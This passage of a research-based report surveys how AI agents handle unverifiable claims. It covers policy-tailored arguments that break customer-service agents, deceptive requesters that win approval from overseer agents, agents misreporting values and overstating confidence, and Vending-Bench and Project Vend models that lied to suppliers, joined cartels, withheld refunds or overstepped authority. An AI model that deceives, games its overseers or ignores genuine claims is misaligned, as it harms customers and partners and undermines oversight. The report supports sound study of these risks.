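| Arguments fitted to the airline's policy | 70% | 85% |

Emotional appeals succeeded in only 6 more of the 80 tries than plain requests, a difference that could be due to chance. Arguments fitted to the policy succeeded in 22 more. These arguments often combined knowledge of the rules with false claims that the customer was eligible. When the researchers removed the part of their system that looked up the relevant rules, the success rate fell from 70% to 55%. Knowing the rules also helped people game the payment formula in the Kenyan phone experiment.

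The agent broke its rules in 42.5% of tries even when the customer used no strategy, so many of its inclusion errors didn't depend on clever manipulation. Its mistakes were concentrated in certain tasks. It followed its rules in all four tries on 8 of the 20 tasks and often broke them on the rest. If every plain request had the same 42.5% chance of success, the agent would have broken its rules at least once on 89% of tasks, rather than the actual 60%. When the customer used arguments fitted to the policy, the agent followed its rules every time on only 3 tasks. A refused customer can often open a new chat, so the results over four tries may be a better guide to a company's losses than the rate for a single try.

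The same agent did much better in an online shop where the one clear rule was to verify a customer's identity before taking sensitive actions. GPT-4o never broke this rule in response to plain requests, and did so in only 2.5% of tries when the arguments were tailored to the policy. A yes-or-no check may be easier to enforce than a policy full of exceptions, but the shop's tasks also differed in other ways. Qwen2.5 70B, however, broke the rule in 18.3% of tries with plain requests and 31.7% with tailored arguments.

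Nakash and colleagues also tested simple defences. Telling the agent that policy outranked the customer's wishes helped little. Repeating the relevant rules before each reply worked best, but customers with tailored arguments still succeeded at least once on more than 80% of the airline tasks, averaged across five models.

### False claims and newer models

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, put more recent models in a similar position. One agent requested approval for something the rules gave grounds to reject, and another, acting as overseer, decided whether to approve it. The requests concerned a plan for handling personal data, code with a security flaw, and a draft research report.

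Overseers approved 8% of requests from agents that were not instructed to influence them, 14% from agents instructed to threaten them, 27% from agents instructed to persuade them, and 40% from agents instructed to deceive them. Here too, false claims worked better than pressure. When overseers rejected a request after a threat, they usually identified the threat and said it was irrelevant to the decision.

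An overseer that resisted deception in one setting could still be deceived in another. The table shows how much instructions to deceive changed approval rates, in percentage points, averaged over six requesting models.

| Overseer | Personal data | Computer code | Research report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −2 | +30 | +12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +53 | +41 | +20 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +60 | +23 | +10 |

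Overseers' limited ability to check claims may explain part of this pattern. In the code reviews, many deceptive requesters made claims about how a company would use the code, and the available documents neither confirmed nor contradicted these claims. Overseers often repeated them as facts. Requesters can make such claims just as easily when they are false, so an overseer that accepts them gives every requester a reason to make them.

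The comparison probably overstates the effect of a lie told once. Ordinary conversations ended with the overseer's first decision, while agents instructed to influence the overseer could continue after a rejection. Deception had raised approvals by only 5 percentage points at the overseer's first reply, but by 31 points at the end of the conversation. Some of that increase may come from the overseer's extra chances to approve.

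Smith and colleagues also counted cases of "capability deception", in which an agent misrepresents its own abilities, either feigning weakness to avoid scrutiny or exaggerating its strength to deter challenges. Capability deception appeared in 10% of conversations where the requester had instructions to deceive, while false statements about other facts appeared in 77%. The 10% includes both kinds of capability deception, so feigned weakness appeared in at most 10% of these conversations. In one case of exaggeration, an agent said it was passing on a binding order from a data protection officer, though no such order existed. Feigning weakness would have helped these agents little, because approval depended on the proposal and not on how much help the requester needed.

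A scheduling test came closer to testing misrepresented need. Two agents had to agree on a meeting time for their users, and one could gain by lying about when its user was free. When instructed to deceive, it got its preferred time in 69.7% of negotiations, compared with 2.7% when it negotiated fairly. When it used persuasion, it got that time in 36.3% of negotiations, but almost as many ended with no meeting, compared with 13.4% under deception.

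These experiments show what agents can achieve when told to deceive, not how often they would choose to. Even when told to deceive the overseer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 69% of conversations, while the other five models refused in at most 3%. However, agents told to persuade made false claims in 57% of conversations with overseers, although they were told not to invent facts.

### Misreporting without instructions to lie

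In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a reason to mislead its partner but did not instruct it to do so. Two agents controlled simulated drones exploring a grid. In each round, a coordinator named four target cells, each worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. Only the first agent saw these values, which it reported to the second agent. The second agent chose a cell, and then the first agent took one of the others.

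Both agents had to maximise the team's score and, after that, their own. The first agent misreported values in all eight runs. In total, 72 of its 128 reports were false (56%), and the rate in individual runs ranged from 37.5% to 75%. It usually reported a 2 as a 1, or a 1 as a 2.

One round shows how lying helped the first agent. The four cells were worth 2, 1, 0 and −1. If the first agent had been honest, the second would have taken the cell worth 2 and left the one worth 1. Instead, the first agent reported the best cell as worth 0 and the second-best as worth 2, so the second agent took the cell worth 1 and the first took the one worth 2. The team scored 3 points, as it would have with honest reports, so the lie served the first agent's own goal without harming the team's.

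The lie concerned the value of the goods, not the agent's need for them. But like a false claim of need, it relied on hidden information that the second agent couldn't check. If the two agents had shared each round's points equally, the lie would have gained nothing. The coordinator could also have sent the values to both agents. All eight runs used the same goals, so they can't show how often the agent would have misreported values if it had no personal score to protect.

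Another of the team's experiments tested whether agents leave unpleasant work to others. Three agents had five rounds to divide the three steps of a project, and each could claim only one step. They knew the project would fail if any step remained unclaimed. When two of the steps each offered a fifth of the third's reward for the same amount of time, all three runs ended with at least one step unclaimed. Each agent held back from the low-reward steps, hoping another would take them.

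This test is closer to effort withdrawal than the earlier one, in which a model only received a message about other checkers, because these agents could observe and respond to one another's choices. But there were only three runs, and the researchers had given the agents a reward-seeking persona. The agents also lost the project by waiting, whereas someone who exploits a willing helper gets the work done.

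### Overstating ability to win work

An agent benefits from feigning incapacity when weakness attracts help. An agent that earns a fee for each task has the opposite incentive, to look more capable than it is. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies this second case with a mathematical model and then puts a language model in the agent's place.

In their game, a user can complete a task personally, which takes effort *e* and always works, or pay an agent a smaller fee *c* and risk failure. Success is worth *r*. The agent knows its chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. It gets the fee even if it fails. The user should delegate only if the chance of success is above

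1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*

Suppose *r* is 10, *e* is 6 and *c* is 3, so the threshold is 70%. The agent has a 90% chance of success on the easy half of the tasks and a 30% chance on the hard half. On average, the user gains 2 units by delegating an easy task and loses 4 by delegating a hard one. With honest reports, the user delegates only the easy half and gains an average of 1 unit per task.

Arghal and colleagues prove that if the agent cares only about its fees, honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round of their two-round game. If the user believed every report, an agent that bluffed and failed would just look unlucky, so bluffing would bring a fee without harming the agent's reputation for honesty.

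Under the theory, an agent may also understate its confidence. The user sees how well the agent performs only after delegating, so an agent that expects to fail can protect its reputation by discouraging the user from delegating. An agent with a good chance of success might also report low confidence, but only if the user thinks most agents are dishonest.

In the experiment, the language model mostly overstated its ability. The researchers told the model its true chance of success, so poor self-knowledge couldn't explain its false reports. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It also exaggerated on real tasks, where it had to estimate its own accuracy. But where the theory predicted that an agent would always bluff, the model sometimes didn't.

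If the 56% figure is applied to the example, the agent also claims high confidence on hard tasks that make up 28% of all tasks. Each of these leaves the user 4 units worse off, which turns the average gain of 1 into a loss of 0.12. A sophisticated user would notice that high-confidence tasks now succeed only about 68.5% of the time, just below the threshold, and would stop delegating. This avoids the loss but doesn't restore the gain, because the user can no longer use the reports to tell the easy tasks from many of the hard ones.

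Arghal and colleagues made a similar calculation for the reports they measured, which lost 68% of the possible gains from delegation. Missing information that even the most sophisticated user could not recover caused 71% of that loss. A sophisticated user could therefore regain about 20% of the possible gains but would still lose about 48%.

The loss depends heavily on the share of agents that are capable. It was 36% of the possible gains if all agents were capable and 562% if none were, which is far worse than never delegating. A user facing only strategic agents should delegate only if more than 64% of them are capable.

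An agent that is bargaining may instead have reason to hide its need. Huang and colleagues had one agent sell to another that had a private maximum price. When the seller knew this maximum, its share of the possible gains reached 56% in one set of negotiations and 68% in another. Knowing only that the buyer was in a hurry had no consistent effect. An agent that reveals its need to a seller may therefore pay a higher price, although revealing it to an aid office may bring more help.

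### What training teaches a model about people

A helper that can't check a claim must rely on its expectations of people in general. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, tested whether training could change those expectations. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles about how people use AI assistants. The articles covered the same tasks, but one copy's articles described users who mainly wanted to help others, and another's described users who mainly wanted to exploit them.

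The copies then played a trust game. Each started with $10 and could send some of it to a partner, who received triple the amount sent and could return some of the money. The table shows the average amounts the models sent after seeing records of ten past exchanges.

| Partner and record | Trained on helpful users | Trained on exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| Person who returned a lot | about $8.60 | $7.30 |
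| AI-assistant user who returned a lot | about $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Person who returned little | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device that returned little | $5.40 | $7.19 |

The suspicion applied to people, especially the AI-assistant users described in the articles. The model trained on articles about exploitative users sent an AI-assistant user about half as much as it sent another person with the same good record. It sent more than $7 when a device with a poor record decided how much to return, so a general tendency to send little doesn't explain the difference.

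More evidence didn't always improve the models' judgement. After three exchanges in which a person returned little, both models sent nothing. After ten such exchanges, the model trained on helpful users sent $4.30, although it had more reason for caution.

The researchers repeated the tests with a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. Again, the copy trained on helpful users sent more to an unfamiliar person than the copy trained on exploitative users ($3.40, compared with $1.10), but the results for the random device differed from the first model's. The copy trained on helpful users sent $6.50 to a device with a poor record, and the copy trained on exploitative users sent $3.50.

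The training also affected cooperation. In a twelve-month simulation, five agents shared a resource that they could exhaust by taking too much. When one agent had been trained on exploitative users, all 15 groups exhausted the resource before the simulation ended, whereas 14 of 15 groups sustained it when that agent had been trained on helpful users instead. In the first month of every run, the agent trained on exploitative users privately planned to mislead the others, so the training affected its honesty as well as its trust.

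Such suspicion could lead to exclusion errors. The Qwen model trained on exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, while the other models did so for at most 2%. A company that trained its agent on many accounts of fraud might reduce losses to dishonest customers but insult or refuse honest ones. The trust game can't show how large this effect would be for people in need, because it rewards partners who return money, and a needy partner may have to keep it.

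### Testing honest and feigned need together

An agent that refused every request would get a perfect score in the tests by Zhang, Nakash and colleagues, and Smith and colleagues, because the customers and requesters in these tests always want something that the rules forbid or give grounds to reject. The tests measure inclusion errors but can't show how many deserving claimants a stricter agent would turn away. A defence that seems to work might just make the agent refuse more often.

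Most of these claimants also had a fixed role. Nakash and colleagues' customers always pursued the forbidden action, and Smith and colleagues told their requesters which kind of influence to use. The drone agent could lie or tell the truth, but its partner could not discover the lies and respond. In Kumar and colleagues' trust game, the helper reacted to its partner's record, but the researchers had written that record in advance.

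The confidence game comes closest to a contest between a strategic claimant and an adapting helper, because the agent can be honest and the user's trust changes with the results. But the agent gains by appearing capable rather than needy. Few experiments let a claimant choose between honest and feigned need while the helper learns from earlier rounds. Trials in which models run shops involve repeated dealings with customers, but the researchers don't control what each customer needs.

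A fuller experiment would assign each claimant a level of need that the helper couldn't see, and let the claimant report it truthfully or not. Some claimants would face a helper that gave more to those who reported greater need, and others would face a helper that gave everyone the same. If claimants reported more need to the first helper than to the second, the difference would measure exploitation, since mistakes common to both groups would cancel out. The researchers would know each claimant's true need, so they could also count both kinds of error.

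Such an experiment would have to run for many rounds, because trust and false claims may rise and fall in a cycle, as in Kane and Zollman's model of signalling. The helper would look easy to exploit if the test ended during a trusting phase and safe if it ended during a suspicious one, even though it might then be refusing people who needed help.

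## AI agents in charge of goods and money

Language models have also run real shops for weeks at a time. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small fridge, some baskets of snacks and a self-checkout tablet in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked over Slack with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the fridge and did not tell Claudius that it was also the wholesaler.

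The shop lost money. Claudius gave discount codes to customers who pressed for them and let other people use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away some items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius said this was an excellent point and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

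Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to agree to requests. That may explain the discounts, but not all the losses. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15, which a shopkeeper eager to please would have ordered. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. It had quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost, a mistake that can lose money even if every customer is honest.

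### Persuasion without a plea

None of the incidents that Anthropic describes involved a customer claiming hardship. Most customers asked for a better deal, and an employee who asks for a discount hasn't misrepresented anything. These cases are therefore evidence that the model gave things away on request, like the agents that did favours for other agents, not that it was deceived by false claims of need.

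Some customers made claims that Claudius couldn't check. When the shop held a vote to name a new manager, one employee said that their entire part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a name that a colleague, Mihir, had suggested. Claudius accepted this without evidence. It then confused naming the manager with choosing one, and announced that Mihir was now chief executive. This resembles a Sybil attack, because Claudius counted one person's word as many votes, but the prize was a joke rather than a share of anything scarce.

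### What changed in phase two

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a longer trial with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, look up customers' past orders, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It also had to research each new product's price and delivery time before making an offer. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but weeks in which the shop lost money became rare.

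Collecting payment first protects a shop without requiring it to judge the customer's character. The shop no longer bears the cost of a cube that someone orders and never pays for, whether that person is a cheat or just forgetful.

Anthropic also appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's chief executive, partly to stop it giving so much away. Discounts then fell by about 80% and free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and a shop loses the whole price on a refund, compared with only part of it on a discount. Suppose a shop reduces the number of 25% discounts it gives from 100 to 20, which saves the price of 20 items. If its refunds rise from 10 to 30 over the same period, the 20 extra refunds cancel that saving.

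Seymour approved nearly 90% of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, though it refused more than 100. It was a poor choice to make these decisions for a soft-hearted helper, because it ran on the same model as Claudius and, Anthropic thinks, shared many of its blind spots.

Anthropic made many changes over the same months, so it is hard to tell which helped most. The company gives more credit to the procedures and better instructions than to the chief executive. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so discounts might have fallen even with the old model.

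Determined customers could still lead the agents into mistakes. Claudius and Seymour were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of a large order of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. When another employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius offered them a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone.

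Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test both versions of the shop, and the reporters found ways to get free goods. According to Futurism, the agents at the *Journal* started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

### A model that paid the swindlers

Office staff play tricks at irregular intervals, so researchers can't easily compare models. Andon Labs therefore also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench 2, in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. Its score is the money it has at the end. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page lists adversarial suppliers among the difficulties, and some of these suppliers are frauds.

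Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as its predecessor, Opus 4.7. In one run it paid over $9,000 for a "membership". There were few runs, so one loss of that size could account for much of the difference. But Opus 4.8 also bargained badly with other suppliers, accepting prices about twice as high as Opus 4.7 did.

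Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 and some other recent Claude models had lied about paying refunds and had used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Andon Labs found no such conduct in Opus 4.8, although the model still joined price cartels. A more honest model might also be more trusting, and therefore easier to cheat.

Andon Labs's more mundane hypothesis is that the agent loses details from its memory. A simulated year produces far more text than a model can consider at once, so the agent regularly condenses its older messages into a summary. If the summary leaves out a bad supplier, the agent might well pay it again. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 and had to condense its memory more than twice as often. When Andon Labs lowered the setting, Opus 4.8 earned much more, but still less than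 Opus 4.7, so lost memory may be only part of the explanation.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, which reports on the model's abilities and risks, lists weak robustness against adversarial agents as one reason for the poor result. This is consistent with the payments to swindlers but barely explains them, since a model could lack robustness because it trusts too easily, forgets, or doesn't check.

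### A model that ignored its customers

Two months later, Claude Opus 5 had the opposite problem. Andon Labs ran it in the simulation's arena, where several models operate machines at the same location and can email one another. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cites company figures showing that, over six runs, Opus 5 refunded its customers a total of $8.54, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won.

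Opus 4.8 paid cheats, and Opus 5 turned away honest claimants. These failures are not two ends of one scale, because Opus 5 wasn't trying to tell honest customers from dishonest ones. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and effort, with no clear penalty. A helper that refuses for this reason would refuse just as readily if it knew that every complaint was true.

TechRepublic says these complaints should have led to refunds. The totals alone, $8.54 and $655, don't show how many customers complained or how many complaints were genuine, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of exclusion or inclusion errors.

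The way the simulation keeps score also matters. Suppose 100 customers each ask for $3 back, and 80 of them have a genuine complaint.

| Policy | Paid to genuine claimants | Paid to false claimants | Effect on the agent's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone | $240 | $60 | −$300 |
| Pay only genuine claimants | $240 | $0 | −$240 |
| Pay nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The agent keeps $60 more by judging every complaint correctly than by paying everyone, and another $240 by ignoring all complaints. Unless customers buy elsewhere or somebody imposes a penalty, an agent that is only trying to maximize its balance has no reason to find out who is telling the truth. The arena had a channel for reporting misconduct to management, but every report got the same automatic reply, that management might or might not act on it, and nothing happened.

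### Does GPT-5.6 Sol escape the trade-off?

GPT-5.6 Sol paid about $109 in refunds per run and still won, beating an agent that paid almost none. TechFeed reports final arena balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. If customers had still bought just as much afterwards, refusing every refund would have added at most about 1.5% to GPT-5.6 Sol's balance.

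To escape the trade-off, an agent would have to pay genuine claimants and refuse false ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's $655 is good evidence that treating customers fairly can cost little, but it doesn't show whether the model could tell who deserved the money. It could have reached that figure by judging each complaint well or by paying everyone who asked. The figure also doesn't show how the model dealt with fraudulent suppliers, the test that Opus 4.8 failed.

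GPT-5.6 Sol also won partly through unfair tactics. According to the news site TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), it persuaded its rivals to sell drinks that cost them $1.50 for no less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Customers in the arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin could win it most of the sales.

In the solo version of the test, Opus 5 averaged $11,182 (±$2,094) and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $9,619 (±$1,338), according to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard. The margins overlap, so Opus 5's lead could be due to chance.

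Results from newer models weaken the case for a simple link between misconduct and profit. The next table shows balances from the solo test alongside conduct reported from either version of the test. Most of the data comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average solo balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
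| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games, paid almost no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Paid $655 in refunds over six arena games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected cartels, lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

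The model with the highest balance never lied, so an agent can evidently do well in this simulation without cheating its partners. But the models differ in many ways besides honesty, and an agent that is honest with others may still be easy to fool. To test for a trade-off, Andon Labs would have to measure both kinds of error, make a single change, such as telling the agent to be more suspicious, and see whether reducing one kind of error increased the other.

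### When the agent makes the false claim

In the same simulations, language models also make requests of their business partners. *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir, amenazar* (Miranda, 2026) reports that Opus 5 falsely told a supplier that a delivery contained the wrong items. It claimed to have physically opened the box to check, which a program can't do, and demanded 72 free replacement units. The supplier sent them. Opus 5 had ignored complaints from its own customers, and it gained from this invented one because the supplier was more generous than it had been.

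Opus 5.5 made up more detailed evidence. It multiplied the prices it had paid one distributor by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its old prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. The competing supplier matched the false price.

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it invented the number. This rules out misremembering, which is common in these long runs. It also makes the evidence of deception stronger than in the case of the banking agent, whose crash messages may have been real.

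The motive is harder to establish, because Vending-Bench has told models to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance, and a model may treat a lie as part of the game. Opus 4.8 was often aware that it was in a simulation. When it declined to do something unethical, it seemed to do so more to avoid a penalty in the simulation than because it objected to the act. The experimenters gave these models a goal that lying helped them reach, though nobody told them to lie, as with the drone agent that misreported the value of cells.

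### The $450,000 gift

A case from February 2026 involved tokens with a real market price and a direct plea for help. The agent, Lobstar Wilde, ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its own through ordinary apps and accounts. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, its developer, pashpashpash, describes giving it a Twitter account, a wallet holding $50,000 and permission to do whatever it liked.

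Strangers soon created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name, and one of them gave it 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began picking out people who begged for money in replies to its posts. It would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of the tokens, send them to the beggar and post a mocking comment.

The mistake happened in several steps:

1. The agent's session crashed because the name of a tool in one message exceeded a limit of 200 characters.
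2. The developer started a new session, which erased everything that existed only in the old conversation. The agent had never saved a note about its 52 million tokens.
3. It read its old messages to catch up. It rediscovered its habit of giving to beggars, but not how many tokens it already held.
4. Someone asked for 4 solana, a cryptocurrency, worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus infection.
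5. The agent bought about $300 worth of its own token. It checked its balance only after the purchase, took all 52 million tokens for what it had just bought, and sent everything.

The tokens were worth roughly $450,000 at the market price, although selling so many at once would probably have brought in less. The intended gift was less than 0.1% of that. A limit of $500 per transfer would have prevented the accident, but the person with the sick uncle could still have collected $300.

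The agent seems not to have believed the story. The developer calls the story "made up" and describes the agent as looking for someone new to toy with, which fits its earlier gifts. However, this is the developer's interpretation, and the account doesn't include the agent's reasoning before the transfer. The developer also had some reason to enjoy the publicity, because trading in the token generated fees for the agent's wallet, which held over $300,000 by the end of the day.

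An agent that gives money to people who beg rewards begging, even if it doesn't believe them. The mockery that came with each gift burdened claimants, rather like an ordeal, but it would mainly have deterred people who were easily embarrassed. The agent was less easily exploited when it asked for evidence. On the same day, it paid strangers $500 each for small tasks and disqualified three who had faked their results with AI-generated images and pictures from a search engine.

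The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an AI-written summary in a database of AI incidents, puts the loss at $441,000 and says the bot misread a request for a small donation. The developer's account of the mechanism is more credible because it explains where the extra tokens came from and why the agent didn't know about them. Better judgement of pleas would address a misread request, but preventing the failure the developer describes requires saved balances and a check before each purchase as well as after it.

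The transfer proves that an agent with a wallet can give away a fortune in response to a doubtful request. We don't know how often agents do so, because nobody has counted the agents that hold money or the pleas they turned down. Project Vend has the same gap. Twenty successful tricks could come from 25 attempts or from 2,500, and a success such as getting a free tungsten cube is more likely to be reported than a refusal. The customers were also unusual. Anthropic's employees tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, and the seven machines in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) were all in the offices of AI companies or businesses close to the industry. Shoppers elsewhere might try fewer tricks, or they might have more to gain from successful ones.
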